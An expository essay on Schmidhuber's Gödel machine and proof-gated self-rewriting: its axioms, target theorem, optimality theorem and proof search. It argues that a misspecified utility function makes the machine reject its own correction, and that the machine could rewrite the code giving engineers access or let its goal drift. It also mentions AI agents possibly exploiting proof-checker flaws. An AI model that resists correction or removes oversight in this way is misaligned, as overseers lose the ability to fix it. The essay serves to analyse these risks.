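# Gödel machines and proof-gated self-rewriting: does the first utility function become permanent?

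## Programs that rewrite themselves, and why one would demand a proof

A self-rewriting program changes its own code while it runs. Such a change, called a *self-rewrite*, can reach any part of the program, including the code that decides on later changes. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. It judges usefulness by a *utility function*, a formula that gives each possible course of events a number, and tries to make the expected value of that number as high as possible. The designers write the first such formula, the *initial utility function*, before the first self-rewrite. If they write it badly, the program will use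 the bad formula to assess every proposal for a better one.

### What a self-rewrite can remove

A postal company might use a program to sort letters. The program reads the address on each envelope and picks a bin. Once an hour it pulls fifty letters back out, rereads them slowly and counts the mistakes. When the count goes up, a learning routine adjusts the numbers the program uses to recognise handwriting.

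Most machine learning works this way. In Schmidhuber's terms, the components that can change are the learner's *policy*, and the procedure that changes them is the *learning algorithm*. People write the learning algorithm, and learning doesn't alter it, so a bad adjustment does limited damage. If an adjustment makes the sorter confuse 1s with 7s, the hourly error count rises, and the learning algorithm, which is still intact, moves the numbers back.

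Suppose the program can now rewrite itself. It deletes the hourly recount because the recount takes up four per cent of its running time, and throughput rises. If the new version also begins to misread postcodes, the learning routine can't correct the mistake, because the recount that would have detected it is gone. The *successor*, the program that exists after the rewrite, then assesses the next proposal with whatever checks the last rewrite left in place.

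An obvious precaution is to try each change and undo it if things get worse. Schmidhuber's group had already built learners that did this. Their *success-story algorithm* periodically reversed self-modifications that had not led to faster reward intake, and learners using it solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. One weakness was that the code under review also computed when the reviews took place. A more basic difficulty is that a program acting in the world has only one life, and the value of a change depends on everything that follows it. As Schmidhuber points out, fully testing one change would take that whole life, leaving no time to test another.

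A proof about how the test would turn out can be far shorter than the test. It also comes before the change, while the old program is still intact. These are reasons to build a system whose *gate*, the part that accepts or rejects a proposed self-rewrite, accepts a rewrite only when given a proof.

### Expected utility

A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and "this rewrite is an improvement" is not precise, because nobody knows for certain what a rewrite will lead to. Decision theorists handle such uncertainty with *expected utility*. They take each outcome an act might have, multiply its utility by its probability given the act, and add up the products:

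EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Without it, the walker either gets wet (utility 0) or stays dry with free hands (utility 10), so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. Likewise, a self-rewrite with a 0.6 chance of jamming the letter sorter (utility 0) and a 0.4 chance of doubling its speed (utility 10) has an expected utility of 4, which is worse than making no change if that is worth 5.

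The entry then changes the utilities to 2 for getting wet, 4 for carrying the umbrella, and 8 for walking free and dry. The outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes from taking the umbrella to leaving it.

Anyone who writes a utility function into a machine has to get right how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard way to measure this, which is to ask about gambles. Suppose a person likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.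 This is manageable for three cities, but designers of a general-purpose machine would need such an answer for every course of events the machine might bring about. A utility function that differs from what they wanted is *misspecified*, even if it puts every outcome in the right order.

### Axioms, rules and mechanical checking

The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. It starts from *axioms*, which are statements assumed without proof, and uses *rules of inference* to derive each new line from earlier ones. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, derives "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q". A very small proof about the letter sorter could run as follows.

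1. Axiom: with routine B the program sorts more letters per hour than with routine A.
2. Axiom: if the program sorts more letters per hour with routine B than with routine A, then switching from A to B raises utility.
3. From lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens: switching from A to B raises utility.

A program needs no insight to check a proof. It only has to confirm that each line either is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* makes this part of the definition of a formal system, which must have mechanical methods for recognising axioms and legitimate uses of rules.

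Computers can check proofs that are too long for any person to read. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. One independent checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking time is therefore not a reason to reject a gate that requires proofs, but finding the proofs could still be impractical.

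### What a checked proof leaves open

When a machine proves that its next rewrite is beneficial, the proof checker guarantees only that this conclusion follows from the axioms. The axioms could still be inconsistent or false of the world, and the goal they express could differ from the one people wanted.

*Validity* means that every line is an axiom or follows by a rule. In the three-line proof above, line 3 does follow. A check of validity is only as reliable as the checker, which is itself software. Lean sends every proof through a small trusted component, the kernel, and AI agents have become good at finding flaws in it, as Leonardo de Moura reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Some users began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a flaw instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an agent attempt this without explicit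 instructions. The usual remedy is to run several independently written checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. A self-rewriting program adds a problem that mathematicians do not face, because it may be free to rewrite its own checker.

Axioms are *consistent* if no contradiction follows from them. If the letter sorter's axioms also included the statement that routine B does not sort more letters per hour than routine A, they would be inconsistent. Every statement can be derived from inconsistent axioms, so there would be a valid proof to get any rewrite through the gate, including one that wipes the disk.

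Consistent axioms can still be false of the world. Engineers may have timed routine B on a machine with plenty of memory, for example, when it runs slowly on the machine in the sorting office. The proof would not reveal the error. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it depends only on three standard axioms of Lean's logic, none of them about a physical thing, but a proof about a running program cannot avoid it. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have proved that its code behaves as specified. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind those proofs, including that the hardware works and that the start-up code and, in the version for ARM processors, some 340 lines of assembly code are correct. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the guarantees no longer hold. The page treats the consistency of the logic and the correctness of the checker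 as separate assumptions, and advises readers to worry about the hardware and low-level code first. That order of concern seems right for self-rewriting programs too, since they need axioms about their surroundings as well as their circuits.

The goal can still be wrong. Suppose routine B is faster on the real machine because it skips the second line of each address. The proof is valid and the axioms are consistent and true, but letters go to the wrong houses because line 2 equated utility with letters per hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* similarly notes that Lean can establish that a mathematical statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended.

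This happens in practice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read claims of machine verification, looked at a large release of mathematics papers by OpenAI. In a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), it found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a corollary from the same paper.

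Mathematicians have a defence against this. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities treated the correctness of the statement and the validity of the proof as separate criteria before certifying the Riemann proof. For the statement, they relied on a version that experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A utility function for a machine acting in the world has no vetted version to be checked against.

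### Gödel's theorems

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of formal systems. The first, in its modern form, states that any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. The second states that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. A statement that is unprovable in one system can still be proved in another, since anyone can add it as a new axiom, although the enlarged system will have gaps of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against the common misreading that the first theorem shows some truths to be beyond all proof. For a program that must prove a rewrite is beneficial before making it, the first theorem means that some beneficial rewrites may never be made because their benefit does not follow from the axioms, as Schmidhuber concedes. The second means that the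 program cannot use its axioms to rule out a contradiction among them. The same limit applies to con-leche, a new checker built by Lean's developers, which comes with a proof of its own consistency that assumes the consistency of set theory. A closely related theorem by Martin Löb causes trouble when a program has to trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

### Correction from inside and from outside

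Suppose the postal company finds out that letters are going astray. Its engineers can stop the sorter, restore the recount and write a new utility function that counts letters delivered to the right address. This is *correction from outside*, in which people change the code, the reward or the hardware. In *correction from inside*, the system repairs itself through the self-rewrites it accepts.

The machine can correct many of its own faults. If the utility function is right and the recount is merely slow, a proof that a faster recount raises utility may be easy to find, and nobody has to intervene. But a fault in the utility function itself can block its own correction. If the function counts letters sorted per hour, restoring the recount lowers utility. So does adopting a function that rewards accuracy, since the successor would work more carefully and sort fewer letters. If the axioms are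 true, there can be no proof that either change raises utility, so a machine that requires such a proof will reject both. Schmidhuber allows his machine to change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

People can correct the machine from outside without such a proof, as long as someone notices the fault and still has access to the machine. But a program that can rewrite any part of itself can in principle rewrite the parts that give its engineers access. Whether such a rewrite would pass the proof gate depends, again, on the utility function.

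If every change must satisfy the current utility function, whether the first one is permanent depends on what "permanent" means. The function might stay in the code character for character. It might be replaced by a function selected using its own criteria. Or no self-rewrite might ever change it, yet an engineer could still easily overwrite it. Existing designs differ on all of these points, so a usable definition of permanence has to come from examining them.

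## Schmidhuber's Gödel machine: how it decides to rewrite itself

The Gödel machine is a good design to examine first because almost nothing in it is fixed. Schmidhuber posted the first description in September 2003. The fifth version, posted in December 2006, works out one example in detail. The machine can run on any ordinary computer. Its software earns reward in its environment while searching for proofs that some change to its own code would earn more.

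### The solver, the searcher and the goal

The machine has a single life of steps t = 1, 2, 3, ..., T, and its designers may not know T in advance. At step t, the contents of the machine's memory form a string of bits, the state s(t), and the outside world has the state Env(t). At each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation, which changes s according to a fixed rule.

Some stretches of memory have names. The hardware stores the number of the current step in *time* and inputs from the environment in *x*. Outputs, such as signals to a robot's motors, go in *y*. The software, *p*, initially contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any program, even a poor one. For instance, it can be a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The searcher runs alongside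 the solver and pairs proposed rewrites with proofs.

A typical utility function for the machine is the expected sum of all future rewards:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, a number the machine receives as input. The sum begins at the current step, so rewards already received don't count. E stands for expected value, as in the umbrella example, given the current state of the memory and the environment. μ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. Nobody has to know μ exactly, but the designers must specify a set M of distributions that contains it.

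Many goals fit this formula. Schmidhuber describes a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends when the robot runs out of petrol, falls off a cliff or reaches 100 years. Another machine has to settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify the first proof or disproof. Designers who care more about the worst case than the average can replace the expected sum with something else. The rest of the construction works for any utility function expressible in a formal language.

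Computing time counts against utility under all these goals. Running the searcher leaves the solver fewer steps in which to earn reward, and the designers can also penalize each instruction. The utility function therefore evaluates the searcher as well as the solver.

### What the machine may assume

A proof about future reward needs premises about the machine and its surroundings. The initial software contains six kinds of axiom.

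| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The address of the next instruction goes up by one unless a certain bit signals a jump |
| Reward | Costs of instructions and outputs, values of inputs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits both read 1 |
| Environment | Which distributions could govern the inputs | The environment follows some computable distribution |
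| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, calculus, probability, operations on strings of bits | The standard axioms of probability theory |
| Initial state | Contents of the memory at step 1 | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for u |

The initial-state axioms include a full description of the machine's software, so the searcher can prove theorems about the program it is part of. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code, and the same technique lets the machine contain this description of itself.

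A machine could use axioms like these to prove a theorem about its future inputs. In Schmidhuber's example, if certain bits have certain values, a particular input pattern will appear within 15,597 steps with a probability above 0.998. The theorem holds for every distribution in M. If the designers choose a larger M, it is more likely to contain the real environment, but fewer statements are true of every distribution in it, so the machine can prove less.

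The hardware axioms in the table describe a computer that never makes an error, and Schmidhuber develops this version in detail. Real computers do make errors, and he suggests that a machine with probabilistic hardware axioms may be the most realistic kind. Its proof checker would have to work with statements that are true only with some probability.

### How the searcher builds a proof

The searcher runs small programs called *proof techniques*, whose output is a proof. A technique may read any part of the memory, including the searcher's own code, and has a scratch area for temporary results. To do anything further, it has to use six special instructions:

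- get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom to the current proof.
- apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the kth rule of inference, such as modus ponens, to the mth and nth theorems in the proof and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit those theorems, the machine interrupts the technique.
- delete-theorem(m) removes a theorem to free memory. Later lines can no longer use it.
- set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the scratch area into a variable called *switchprog*. This is the proposed rewrite. It is itself a program, and running it makes the changes.
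- state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the memory and adds what it finds to the proof as a theorem.
- check() tests whether the proof has reached its goal and, if so, starts the rewrite.

Only these instructions can write to the proof, so every line in it is an axiom, a correct inference or an observation of the memory. Because an incorrect line can never be added, check() only has to look at the last line, whereas Lean's kernel has to go through a whole finished proof that may have come from anywhere. The drawback is that a bug in any of these instructions would be as serious as a bug in Lean's kernel.

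The most unusual instruction is state2theorem, because it produces theorems that don't come from the axioms. If a technique calls it at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9, it might allow 5,555 steps for the reading and add the theorem that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. This is how evidence from the environment enters proofs. The instruction also lets the machine run a program and record the output, which is sometimes quicker than deducing it.

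Some parts of the memory change while the machine is reading them. The address of the next instruction, for example, changes many times, because the code that does the reading is itself made of instructions. So state2theorem first checks whether the requested bits might change, and does nothing if they might.

### From a proof to a rewrite

The proof has reached its goal when its last line is a *target theorem*, a statement of the form

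u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁) ]

The function u is the machine's current utility function, and it appears on both sides. The step t₁ is in the near future, when the switch would happen. *Switchbit* is a bit in the memory that starts at 0, and setting it to 1 tells the machine to run switchprog. The sign ⊕ means "with this replacement", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1') is the state of the memory at step t₁ with that bit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The left side is the utility of switching at t₁, and the right side is the utility of carrying on with p, which would keep searching for other rewrites.

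A successful rewrite goes through these steps:

1. A proof technique composes a rewrite in the scratch area and copies it into switchprog.
2. It extends the proof until the last line is a target theorem about that switchprog and some step t₁.
3. It calls check(), which confirms that the last line has the right form.
4. check() works out whether it can still set switchbit before step t₁. If it can't, it exits, and the search continues.
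5. Otherwise it sets switchbit to 1. No other instruction can do this.
6. It reads *time* repeatedly until t₁ has passed.
7. It hands control to switchprog, which no other instruction can start.

The delay until t₁ allows time to find a proof and match it to the machine's real state. A theorem about the moment the search began would be out of date by the time the machine could act on it.

Once switchprog is running, it may overwrite everything except the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as *time* and *x*. It can replace the solver, the searcher, the six instructions, the axioms and the utility function. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, restate the procedure and point out that the text of the axioms lies in this rewritable region. That text is not locked, but only a rewrite that passes the gate can change it.

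Many accepted rewrites would probably be modest. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might only change how it divides its time between solver and searcher, or alter the solver so that it runs experiments to learn about its environment. More boldly, a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years might spend ten of them building faster hardware, after proving that the gain will outweigh the time spent.

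### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses the worry that the machine is greedy, meaning that it takes the first improvement it can prove and so might settle for a small gain and miss a larger one. If the utility function u is formalizable and the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine runs a switchprog after proving a target theorem, starting that switchprog now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.

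The proof is short. If switchbit stays at 0, the machine keeps running p, which includes the searcher. The utility of leaving it at 0 therefore already includes every rewrite the searcher would find later, possibly infinitely many, and the reward that would follow. If waiting for one of those rewrites were at least as good as switching now, the right side of the target theorem would be at least as large as the left. The theorem would then be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

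That last step needs more than consistency because, as the example of routine B showed, consistent axioms can be false of the real machine and can then yield a false target theorem. The argument holds if the axioms are true. When Zhang and colleagues restate the theorem, they repeat the original wording and treat consistency as enough to guarantee that the proof compares utilities correctly.

"Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it may seem, because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what this particular machine would otherwise have done. If the searcher would never find a better rewrite, or never prove its value, that rewrite adds nothing to the value of waiting. Another Gödel machine with the same goal but different axioms or a different searcher could make different rewrites, and each would be globally optimal in this sense.

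A relaxed version replaces > with ≥ in the target theorem. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse, which guarantees only that starting the present switchprog is at least as good as waiting. Schmidhuber illustrates this with an agent that has an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, when the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should leave now and settle the details later. A possible drawback is that the relaxed version also allows changes that gain nothing, so code with no effect on expected reward can gradually change.

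### A worked example

Suppose a machine has 900 million steps left and solves one task per million steps. Its utility is the number of tasks it solves. If it doesn't rewrite itself now, the searcher will find a rewrite in 200 million steps that makes the solver four times as fast as it is today.

A proof technique now produces a different rewrite, which would double the solver's speed immediately. Installing it takes a million steps, during which the machine solves nothing. One version of the rewrite deletes the searcher, and the other keeps it. If the searcher is kept, the machine finds the fourfold speed-up at the same time as before.

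| Choice | Tasks in the first 200 million steps | Tasks in the last 700 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the fourfold speed-up | 200 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Double the speed, delete the searcher | 398 | 1,400 | 1,798 |
| Double the speed, keep the searcher | 398 | 2,800 | 3,198 |

Deleting the searcher would let the machine solve 1,798 tasks, almost twice the 900 it would solve if it never changed. A greedy search would accept this rewrite, but the Gödel machine does not, because a rewrite must exceed the value on the right side of its target theorem, which is 3,000. The version that keeps the searcher qualifies because it yields 3,198.

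The value of waiting depends on everything the searcher would find. Suppose the fourfold speed-up in the example arrives after 650 million steps instead of 200 million. Waiting for it alone yields only 650 + 1,000 = 1,650 tasks, so deleting the searcher looks better. But suppose the searcher would also find the double-speed version that keeps the searcher, 10 million steps from now. The machine would then solve 10 tasks before that switch, 1,278 at double speed and 1,000 at fourfold speed. Waiting is therefore worth 2,288 tasks, and the machine still does not delete the searcher.

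The example supplies all these figures, but a real machine would have to prove them from its axioms, or at least prove which total is larger, which Schmidhuber stresses is enough. It may be easy to show, for instance, that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the negligible time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are. In the example, a proof would have to establish that the new solver is twice as fast, that installing it takes no more than a million steps, and that the rewrite does not delay the fourfold speed-up by much. The last requirement looks hardest to prove, because it concerns what a proof searcher will discover 200 million steps from now, and the usual way to find that out is to run it. Without such a proof, the machine has to reject both the good rewrite and the bad one.

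### Why one proof is supposed to cover every later rewrite

The first rewrite may replace the searcher and the gate with anything, so one could object that the theorem protects only that rewrite and that the successor could go on to ruin itself. Schmidhuber (2009) raises this objection in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, right after the proof, and replies that the machine makes the first change only if that change is provably useful for all the later changes it makes possible.

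The reply depends on the left side of the target theorem, which is the utility of the rest of the machine's life after the switch, including whatever the successor does to itself. Suppose the twofold speed-up in the example came with a faulty new searcher that would erase the solver after 300 million steps. The machine would solve 398 tasks by step 200 million, another 400 by step 300 million, and then none. That total of 798 is far below 3,000, so the machine could not prove the target theorem and would never install the faulty searcher.

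This is what Schmidhuber means when he writes that all "meta-levels" collapse into one. A single inequality covers changes to the solver, changes to whatever checks the solver, and so on without end, where a designer might otherwise want a separate mechanism for each level. In Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for a general audience, he describes each accepted change as a useful basis for all the changes it affects.

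After the first proof, however, the successor need not prove anything. In *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history, Schmidhuber applies his claim of global optimality even to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. He expects such rewrites to be uncommon and thinks the machine would more often speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries proofs. But if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, the searcher wastes time, so the machine may delete it.

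The first proof also doesn't guarantee that every later rewrite will be an improvement. It concerns expected utility over the machine's whole life, so a successor that sometimes damages itself can still qualify if it does better on average than the old program would have.

The Gödel machine judges each rewrite by the utility function in force when it makes the switch, which for the first rewrite is the initial utility function. It judges proposed changes to the utility function in the same way. The proof that justifies a rewrite must also cover later rewrites that the successor will make based on proofs not yet found, and Löb's theorem makes it doubtful that a machine can prove this about a successor that uses the same axioms.

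### How it searches, and what O() leaves out

The simplest way to find a proof is to generate every possible proof in order of length, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher instead looks through proof techniques, which are programs that print proofs, because a short program can print a very long proof. He calls this method *bias-optimal proof search* (BIOPS) and bases it on Universal Search, an earlier method by the computer scientist Leonid Levin.

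BIOPS gives each technique w a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. If the programming language has K instructions and w is l instructions long, P(w) can be 1/Kˡ. The search goes through phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i it runs each technique whose probability is at least 1/2ⁱ for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, and clears the scratch area before trying the next.

With only two instructions in the language, a technique two instructions long has a probability of 1/4. In phase 5 it gets 32 × 1/4 = 8 steps, while a technique five instructions long gets one. In phase 6 both allowances double, and techniques six instructions long get their first step. No technique can block the search by running forever, and every technique eventually gets as many steps as it needs.

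Suppose some technique w would find the required proof in f(k) steps, where k measures the difficulty of the task. BIOPS runs w for that many steps once 2ⁱ reaches f(k)/P(w), and the total time up to that point is a small multiple of f(k)/P(w). Since 1/P(w) doesn't depend on k, BIOPS takes O(f(k)) steps, meaning at most a constant times f(k). Up to that constant factor, it is as fast as the best technique, even though nobody knows in advance which technique that is.

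The constant can be enormous. With ten instructions in the language, a technique fifty instructions long has a probability of 1/10⁵⁰, so BIOPS could take about 10⁵⁰ times as long as the technique itself and still meet the guarantee. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 10³² seconds for 10⁵⁰ steps, which is more than 10¹⁴ times the age of the universe.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the initial proof searcher is slow, but it is part of the machine's program p, so the machine can prove things about it and replace it with a faster one. The utility function counts actual steps, so it takes account of a constant factor of 10⁵⁰, which O() notation ignores. Being able to replace the searcher is an advantage over a fixed search method, but the machine has to find the first replacement with the slow searcher. Schmidhuber closes by asking which useful theorems designers should add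 as initial axioms so that the machine doesn't have to derive them.

Schmidhuber also describes a way to speed up later proof searches. If the first rewrite leaves the searcher intact, BIOPS can store the technique that worked and spend half its time on new techniques that begin with it. This leads to the next proof sooner if the old technique helps, with only a small loss otherwise.

The Global Optimality Theorem holds for any initial searcher, so the designers don't have to use BIOPS. In 2006, Schmidhuber answered doubts about automated theorem proving by pointing to the growing role of computers in major proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem. Those doubts are much weaker now that AI can write long proofs in Lean, and a modern AI prover would be a far better initial searcher than BIOPS. It would still need true axioms about the environment.

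### Hutter's fixed searchers

Two designs by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter come closest to the Gödel machine. Both search for proofs about programs, but neither can ever change its proof searcher.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) presents the algorithm that Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH. The algorithm spends 10 per cent of its time listing proofs that some program solves the given problem within some time bound, 10 per cent computing those bounds, and 80 per cent running the program with the best bound so far. Apart from additive terms, it takes at most five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem. (Schmidhuber gives the factor as just over 1, but Hutter gets it no lower than just over 4.) One of the additive terms doubles with every extra bit of proof length and exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps for a 1,000-bit proof.

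The other design, AIXI(t,l), appeared in Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000). Before acting, it examines every proof up to a set length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. In each cycle after that, it runs all of these programs and takes the action output by the one with the highest estimate. Here too the running time is exponential in both the length of the proofs and the length of the programs.

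A Gödel machine could use AIXI(t,l) as its initial solver and then improve on it. In Schmidhuber's example, the best strategy in some environment is to press a lever repeatedly. AIXI(t,l) would first complete its long setup phase, getting no reward in the meantime. With suitable axioms, a Gödel machine could find a short proof that it would get more reward by interrupting the setup to start pressing the lever.

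### Improvements the machine will never make

A Gödel machine ignores every improvement it cannot prove useful. Part of this limit comes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and would remain even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber notes that one can even construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove any target theorem. A real machine also has limited time and memory, so it misses improvements whose proofs exist but are too long or too hard to find.

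Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that a gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. They give a program a score of 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Replacing p with q is an improvement if p scores 0 and q scores 1. Given unlimited time, a computer could list all the replacements that a proof-checking gate accepts by generating every proof in turn, but no computer could list all the true improvements. It would have to recognise every program that scores 0, including those that run forever, and running a program for any length of time cannot confirm that it will never halt. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the first list would produce the second, which is impossible.

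This result is about programs that may run for any length of time, while a Gödel machine with a finite life deals with a limited number of events. Schmidhuber makes the same point about Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs compute. He considers the theorem's infinite classes of functions irrelevant to a machine that will meet finitely many situations before step T. That seems fair, but it mostly replaces one difficulty with another. A finite machine could in principle settle a question about its own future by running through that future, but proofs were meant to replace that lifelong test. In practice, lack of time is likely to limit the machine more than Gödel's theorem does.

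Schmidhuber's other defence is that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". People couldn't prove it either, but engineers routinely adopt unproven changes because they worked in trials or on similar machines, and they are often right. A Gödel machine can also learn from trials, since its axioms include probability theory and it only has to prove that a change raises *expected* utility. But its designers must have supplied axioms strong enough to derive a theorem about the future from trial results.

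A Gödel machine keeps its current code when there is no proof either way. If the axioms are too weak or the searcher is too slow, it will never replace its initial software or its initial utility function.

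## What happens when the Gödel machine's goal or axioms are wrong

The Global Optimality Theorem takes the utility function and the axioms as given. If the designers made a mistake in either, a Gödel machine can keep making rewrites that are optimal in the theorem's sense while the results get worse for them. Whether it can repair the mistake depends on which parts of itself it is allowed to change and how it judges those changes.

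### When the machine may change its goal

Schmidhuber's rule that a new utility function must be provably better according to the old one also covers changes to the target theorem. In 2009 he stated a similar condition for the axioms. The machine may modify them to speed things up if the change is provably useful according to the old axioms. For example, it may replace the old axioms with theorems that follow from them, or add such theorems as new axioms.

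People often asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could switch to a "bogus" utility function with unfounded promises of big rewards. He replies that it cannot, because it would first have to prove the switch useful according to its present function. For example, the letter sorter might consider a function that awards a million points for doing nothing. A successor with this function would collect the points and sort no letters. The target theorem uses the present function on both sides of its comparison, so those points don't count in favor of the switch.

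The machine can therefore rewrite its utility function, but only if it proves that the switch is better by the standard of the current function. Schmidhuber gives no example of a new goal that would meet this condition, though his target theorem clearly allows some.

A Gödel machine could accept a new utility formula that is equivalent to the old one but takes less computing time. In Schmidhuber's sample reward axiom, each input "11" adds 3 to the total reward. If nothing else affects the total, a formula that adds up the rewards one by one gives the same result as one that counts these inputs and multiplies by 3. If the second formula makes proofs shorter, the proof searcher needs less time and the solver collects more reward, so the switch raises utility as measured by the old formula. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) mentions the Gödel machine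 as an example of changes that save computing time and encourage essentially the same behaviour.

The machine could also adopt a different goal if somebody paid it to. Suppose keeping its utility function is worth 100 by that function. A successor with another goal would still earn 60 by the old function as a by-product, and a customer offers a payment for the switch worth 50 by the old function. Switching is then worth 110, so the rewrite passes. From then on, the machine scores every proposal by the new function. It may no longer have the old function in memory, but it switched only because switching scored higher by that function.

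The relaxed target theorem permits more rewrites because it requires only that a rewrite be at least as good. Suppose the sorter's utility function counts only letters per hour, and a rewrite adds a preference for leaving the lights on whenever this doesn't affect the sorting. If installing the rewrite takes no time away from sorting, the successor handles as many letters as before and the rewrite passes. A preference for turning the lights off would pass too. Over many such rewrites, the goal can drift in any direction that leaves the old function's value unchanged.

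If the axioms are true, this drift can't lower expected utility as measured by the original function, because each proof has to cover everything the successor does later. But a new goal may differ from the old one in situations that the axioms rule out, since a difference there doesn't lower expected utility. If the axioms are wrong and such a situation occurs, the machine will act on the new goal, even though nobody chose it.

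### Why a sound gate refuses the repair

Suppose the letter sorter, whose function counts letters per hour instead of correct deliveries, finds a rewrite that would replace the written function with the intended one. The two functions score the options as follows.

| | Keep the written function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the function as written | 100 | 60 |
| Score by what the designers meant | 10 | 80 |

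The designers would want the replacement because it raises their score from 10 to 80. To make the change, the machine has to prove a target theorem that amounts to 60 > 100. If the axioms are true, no such proof exists. A *sound* gate accepts only changes that meet its criterion, so it rejects the repair. The relaxed version also rejects it, because 60 isn't at least 100.

The target theorem doesn't include the scores in the bottom row. The machine might still learn about them, for example by reading the engineers' emails and proving that the engineers meant letters to reach the right address. But this utility function gives no weight to what the engineers meant, so the proof wouldn't affect the comparison.

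A better proof searcher doesn't help, because it would find more ways to raise the written score above 100. If skipping another line of each address raises the written score to 120, that rewrite passes, even if the intended score falls from 10 to 5.

Moser and colleagues prove that such losses can build up over many accepted changes. Their gate scores a program by how many tasks it solves within a time limit, while the true score also counts tasks it solves later. In one example, the starting program solves all ten tasks, but none within the limit. Each update lets the program solve one task in time but makes it stop solving another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This gate uses tests, but one that required proofs about the measured score would have approved the same updates. They suggest re-evaluating from time to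 time with a longer limit, which works only if somebody already knows that slow solutions count.

The same rule blocks both the repair and the bogus function, because both score lower on the present function. The target theorem contains no other criterion the machine could use to tell them apart. A gate that accepted some lower-scoring goals would need a further standard for choosing among them, and the designers would then have to get that standard right.

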